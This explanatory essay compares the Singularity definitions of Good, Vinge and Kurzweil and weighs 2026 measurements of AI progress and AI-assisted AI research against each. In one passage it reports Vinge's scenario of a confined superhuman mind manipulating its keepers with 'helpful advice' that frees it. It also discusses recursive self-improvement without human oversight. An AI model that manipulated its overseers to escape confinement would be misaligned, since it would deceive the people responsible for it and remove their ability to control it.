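Vinge calls the event a singularity because at that point "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Good had said something similar in passing. He wrote that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", and declined to guess what principles later machines would use in their designs.

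Vinge counts rapid technological change as the Singularity only if it produces superhuman minds. Just after his comment on von Neumann, he writes, "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity." Without it, he expected only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". Later in the paper he describes such a future, in which hardware improvements level off in the early 2000s because people can't automate the design work that further improvements require. People are left with very powerful computers, but no superhuman mind emerges. He thought they would see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress.

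But in the same passage he calls the "intellectual runaway" the essence of the Singularity. Engineers might build a superhuman mind that finds its own successor too hard to design, which would satisfy the first description but not the second. His later definitions are closer to the first. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) described the essential change as the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans, and noted that nothing necessarily becomes infinite. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) defined the Singularity as the point when we create, or become, "creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension", and said that later events would be as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

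The word "every" makes Vinge's 2007 definition demanding. A machine that far exceeded people in mathematics but not in writing novels would not meet it. The definition is close to Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which must surpass people in "all" intellectual activities, but Vinge also allows for enhanced humans.

### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind of human quality that runs faster. At a million times human speed, it would do about 19,000 years of human thinking in a week. "Strong superhumanity" is a mind that is better in kind, though he admitted he could not say precisely what it would be like. He doubted that speeding up a dog's mind would give it human insight, even after "a thousand years of doggy living". In the original paper, he added that a dog's mind might do better if someone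 cleverly rewired it first.

This distinction supports his claim that the future becomes unknowable. People could not keep up with a weakly superhuman mind, but given enough time they might follow its reasoning, as a student follows a proof that took someone else years to find. They could not follow a strongly superhuman mind even with unlimited time, just as a dog could not follow a proof however fast it thought. Vinge thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, and that thinking about the strong kind was a better way to guess what life would be like after the Singularity.

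Chalmers separates the two in the same way, by not counting greater speed alone as greater intelligence. By that standard, the example in which design times halve produces only weak superhumanity, however fast the machines become. An explosion that produces strong superhumanity requires machines that find better ways of thinking, which faster chips don't guarantee.

Vinge also thought that strong superhumanity would trouble people even if everything went well. A mind that never grew would, after a few thousand years, be more like a repeating tape loop than a person, while one that kept growing might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been. Kurzweil offers merging with machines as a way for people to continue, but Vinge doubted that what continued would be the same person in any sense we now care about.

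### When Vinge expected it

The abstract of Vinge's 1993 paper begins, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." In the body of the paper, he gave a wider range: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He named specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, and Vinge didn't want to offer another deadline that kept moving. Some readers think the forecast expired in 2023, but his range extends to 2030.

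The thirty-year figure was Vinge's expectation, and he would be surprised by a date outside the range he gave later. If nobody had created superhuman intelligence by 2023, his central forecast was too early, but the range runs to the end of 2030. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but no one did.

Vinge later kept to the same range of dates. In notes that he added to the paper in 2003, he called the range "reasonable". In a 2008 essay for *IEEE Spectrum*, according to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he thought that any of five scenarios could happen by 2030. Four were the routes from 1993, and the fifth, "Digital Gaia", was a network of tiny processors embedded in everyday objects. In notes for a talk, Vinge (2010) repeated the original dates and stood by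 them. But he called the Singularity the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, so he was assuming that no nuclear war or similar disaster would come first.

Vinge was less definite about how long the transition would take. In the 2003 notes, he contrasted a "hard takeoff" of a few hundred hours with a "soft takeoff" of decades or more, which would give people time to plan and experiment. In his 2005 talk, he listed Kurzweil's book as an example of a soft takeoff. In his 2008 essay, he leaned toward a hard takeoff. He imagined researchers getting an experiment right and transforming the world within hours, and cited the Slammer worm, a malicious program that had spread across the internet in minutes. The worm shows that software can spread that quickly, but copying itself was much easier than designing something better.

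The argument against the Singularity that Vinge took most seriously was about software. He wrote in 2003 that even with enough computing power, people might never learn to organise it into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-joking law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only linear progress in software. This is a version of the diminishing returns that Chalmers later described. In his 2007 talk, Vinge called the period that would follow such a failure the "Age of Failed Dreams", and pictured elderly nerds wandering their retirement homes in 2040, asking where the Singularity was.

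## Where the definitions disagree, and what each says about AI in 2026

Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), complained that people were mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one:

- Accelerating Change, whose best-known advocate is Kurzweil. The core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, so people can date future inventions fairly precisely.
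- Event Horizon, which he credits to Vinge. The core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting a cleverer mind requires being as clever.
- Intelligence Explosion, which he credits to Good and himself. The core claim is that minds able to improve minds create a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process produces superintelligence.

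Yudkowsky argued that the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. If technology accelerates, superhuman minds arrive sooner, and they then make the future stranger and speed up work on their successors. But extending Moore's law to 2099 involves forecasting what superhuman minds will do, which the strong Event Horizon claim rules out. It also assumes that those minds won't speed up progress, contrary to the strong Intelligence Explosion claim. Those two strong claims also conflict with each other, because forecasting a surge to superintelligence is forecasting what superhuman minds will do.

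The schools describe claims better than they describe people. Vinge's 1993 paper makes superhuman intelligence and the runaway essential, and unpredictability follows from them, so he belongs to two schools. He didn't hold the strong Event Horizon claim, since he predicted that the new minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows and would copy and merge parts of themselves. Kurzweil's book includes machines that redesign themselves, so he also accepts the core of the third school, but his confidence in smooth curves sets him apart.

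The strong version of the Event Horizon claim also goes too far. Yudkowsky illustrates the claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. A weaker player can predict that Deep Blue will win even though they can't predict its moves.

### Four disagreements

Kurzweil knew that he and Vinge defined the Singularity differently. In the 2005 chapter from The Kurzweil Library, he described Vinge's version as an event resulting "primarily" from greater-than-human minds, but wrote that in his own view it "has many faces". Two points support Kurzweil's broader definition. Superhuman machines depend on chips, factories and money that a wider acceleration supplies, and a cure for ageing would transform life whether people or machines found it. Vinge's focus on greater-than-human minds also has support, because human brains stay much the same, which limits how much change people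 can absorb and how fast they can invent.

Kurzweil's 2005 definition and Vinge's 2007 definition can each be met without the other. Kurzweil's would be met if medicine and molecular manufacturing remade human life within a decade, even if no mind exceeded the human level. Vinge's would be met if engineers built a superhuman mind and locked it in a vault, where it changed nothing. Vinge doubted that such a mind could be kept confined, because he thought a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would find "helpful advice" to give them that incidentally set it free.

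The definitions also disagree about whether machines' self-improvement breaks the trend of accelerating change or continues it. Critics had argued that acceleration must stop once change becomes too fast for people to follow. Kurzweil replied that machines will take over at that point, and that their redesigning themselves faster and faster is "exactly what is predicted" by his formula. This answers the critics well because it explains how the trend could continue after people can no longer keep up.

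Progress may break from Kurzweil's computing curve once machines do the thinking, because every point on the curve came from engineers thinking at human speed. In the same chapter, Kurzweil imagines a brain-like machine that thinks at least a million times faster than a person. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, which would take about two centuries at his rate of one per decade. Progress could still follow his formula if experiments and factories held it back, but he would then need to explain why they would slow it just enough to keep it on his curve.

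Kurzweil wrote that he found it "difficult, although not impossible" to see past the event horizon to life after the Singularity. Physics helps his case because any mind needs energy, so people can already estimate upper limits on how much it could compute. But these limits reveal little about a mind's aims, and many of Kurzweil's most reassuring forecasts concern aims, such as his expectation that the new intelligences will have "great respect" for their biological heritage. Vinge's caution seems more justified on such questions.

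The definitions also disagree about whether the Singularity is an event or a period. Vinge expected it to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and perhaps to surprise even the researchers who set it off. He asked what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" later, and answered that we would be in the "Post-Human era". Kurzweil puts about sixteen years between human-level AI in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. A long transition is plausible because even a brilliant mind would have to start with the laboratories and power stations that people had built, though software is quick to copy and edit, which makes a short one plausible too. Vinge later allowed for a transition lasting decades, which brings his view closer to Kurzweil's.

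Part of the remaining gap comes from what each man counts as the Singularity. Kurzweil wrote that computers at the human level would combine human strengths, such as pattern recognition, with the speed, memory and easy knowledge-sharing of machines. Such computers would already surpass people, so by Kurzweil's timetable Vinge's Singularity would happen around 2029, inside Vinge's window and long before Kurzweil's Singularity.

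| Question | Good (1965) | Vinge (1993) | Kurzweil (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are superhuman minds the defining cause? | Yes, of the intelligence explosion | Yes | No, they are one part of a wider acceleration |
| Does self-improvement break the trend? | Silent | Yes, as a runaway | No, it continues the trend |
| Can people describe life afterwards? | Nearly silent, apart from the word "unimaginable" | Only by analogy | Yes, with difficulty |
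| Is it an event or a period? | Silent | An event, perhaps over within days or months | A period |

### How fast AI is improving

Kurzweil's definition depends on pace. The best-known measure of pace in AI is the time horizon devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR that the horizon on mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. By Kurzweil's figures, the computing power that a dollar buys grows much more slowly, doubling every 16 months.

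The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

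Doublings don't always represent equal progress, either. The statistician William Fithian found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Current models are well past that range, so it can't explain their recent gains.

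A constant doubling time means exponential growth, but Kurzweil predicted that the growth rate would itself rise, and there is evidence of this too. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration in several measures, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI warned that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

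A sharper change appeared in 2026 in OpenAI's records of how well its models predict text they haven't seen. The measure is log-perplexity, or "loss", and lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

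Kurzweil's law does not predict a jump like this. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, it rises by about 7% a year. One measure can jump while the average across all technology rises smoothly, so the jump doesn't refute him, but it gives his formula little support.

The jump may also be a one-off. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that it coincides with an OpenAI model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as the product of two years of research. On this reading, OpenAI had struggled to scale up the first stage of training, then fixed the problem and released two years of ordinary human progress at once. That seems at least as likely as a lasting sevenfold acceleration, because the new trend covers less than a year.

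Broader measures of capability show no matching break, according to the Swedish site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The article reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output.

The pace of AI progress is therefore very fast and has probably increased. But Kurzweil's definition also requires technology to transform human life irreversibly, and these measurements cover only AI development.

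### Whether any machine is superhuman

Vinge's definition depends on how AI compares with people, which a time horizon measures poorly. METR grades tasks by how long people take to do them, so even a very long horizon would show only that a model can do long tasks that people can also do. High scores on human tests would not have satisfied Vinge either. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he didn't consider that the Singularity.

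Results beyond human reach are better evidence, and AI has produced some. An OpenAI model has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, as gw mentions in passing. The problem, which mathematicians had failed to settle for generations, is whether the equations for flowing fluids can develop a mathematical singularity.

Models do worse when success is a matter of judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best when a computer can check the answer.

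Everyday work is also harder than benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a strong objection to using the METR trend to forecast what AI can do in an ordinary job. It is weaker evidence about the limits of AI's abilities, because a model can be unreliable at office work and still solve problems that no mathematician has been able to solve.

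AI in late 2026 is therefore superhuman in parts of mathematics and worse than skilled people at some other work. That does not meet Vinge's 2007 definition, which requires creatures who surpass us in every intellectual and creative dimension. His 1993 definition is less strict. He wrote only of "greater than human intelligence" and did not say how to weigh strengths against weaknesses, so someone who gives most weight to mathematics could argue that a machine has already met it. But Vinge also expected such minds to drive progress themselves, and people still direct most of the research.

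### Machines improving machines

Good's argument depends on whether machines can design better machines, and on how much each generation helps the next. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) separated three feedback loops that Good had treated as one. They expect AI to take over software research first, then chip technology, then chip production, with each loop adding to the ones before. Their estimates assume that AI has replaced human labour in the loop and that regulation, conflict and similar obstacles don't slow it down.

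| Feedback loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance of accelerating progress, including earlier loops | Extra computing power, or its equivalent, before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training methods, data and other software | About 3 months to train a leading model | About 50% | About 10^13 times |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to produce enough new chips | About 75% | A further 10^6 times |
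| Chip production | The number of chips | Years to build factories | About 90% | A further 10^5 times on Earth |

Progress accelerates if doubling the research effort more than doubles the result. This is a measurable version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. For software, Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of cognitive effort, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. In a simple model where better software increases the research effort in proportion, a value of 1.2 means that each doubling takes about 11% less time than the last. At 0.4, each would take nearly three times as long as the last, so progress would slow instead of exploding. For software alone, the evidence therefore puts the odds of the explosion that Good said would "unquestionably" follow at roughly even.

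The most direct evidence from 2026 concerns the software loop. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team studied the company's internal data and interviewed staff. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when the team included models from other companies.

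An explosion requires the speed-up to keep growing, so doubling the pace once is not enough. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent this continued growth. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the usual name now for Good's feedback loop. Mowshowitz says that a naive extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check METR's finding about bottlenecks.

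Reasoning training, rather than AI assistance, may explain the speed-up. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may just have benefited from reasoning training later. If AI assistance were driving progress, OpenAI should have sped up a second time.

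OpenAI's loss data might show that second speed-up. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that this kind of loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that produces reasoning models. A delayed benefit from reasoning training therefore can't easily account for the 2026 break, but gw's explanation, that two years of human research arrived together, still could. A further speed-up at either company, without a backlog of human research to explain it, would be much better evidence of a feedback loop.

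Machines are clearly helping to build better machines, though how much is uncertain. Good's argument starts at a later stage, with a machine that surpasses everyone at everything and no longer needs human designers. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which implies that it hasn't happened yet.

### What people mean when they say it has begun

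In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He took the image from Vinge, but his argument is closer to Kurzweil's. He describes progress as one smooth exponential curve and expects people to merge with machines gradually. He also forecasts life beyond the horizon, predicting that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes. He takes the feedback loop from Good, calling the use of AI in AI research a "larval version of recursive self-improvement".

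Elon Musk wrote on X in January 2026, "We have entered the Singularity", without defining the term. He was replying to David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, who had said he'd completed more personal coding projects over Christmas than in the previous ten years. That speedup is an example of Kurzweil's rapid change, but it doesn't show that a superhuman mind exists or that machines are designing their successors.

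Vinge would probably have taken both statements as signs that the Singularity was approaching. In 1993 he listed symptoms to expect beforehand, including the automation of higher and higher-level jobs and ideas that spread ever faster. He also thought the notion of a Singularity would become "a commonplace" as the event drew near, though the event itself might still come as a great surprise.
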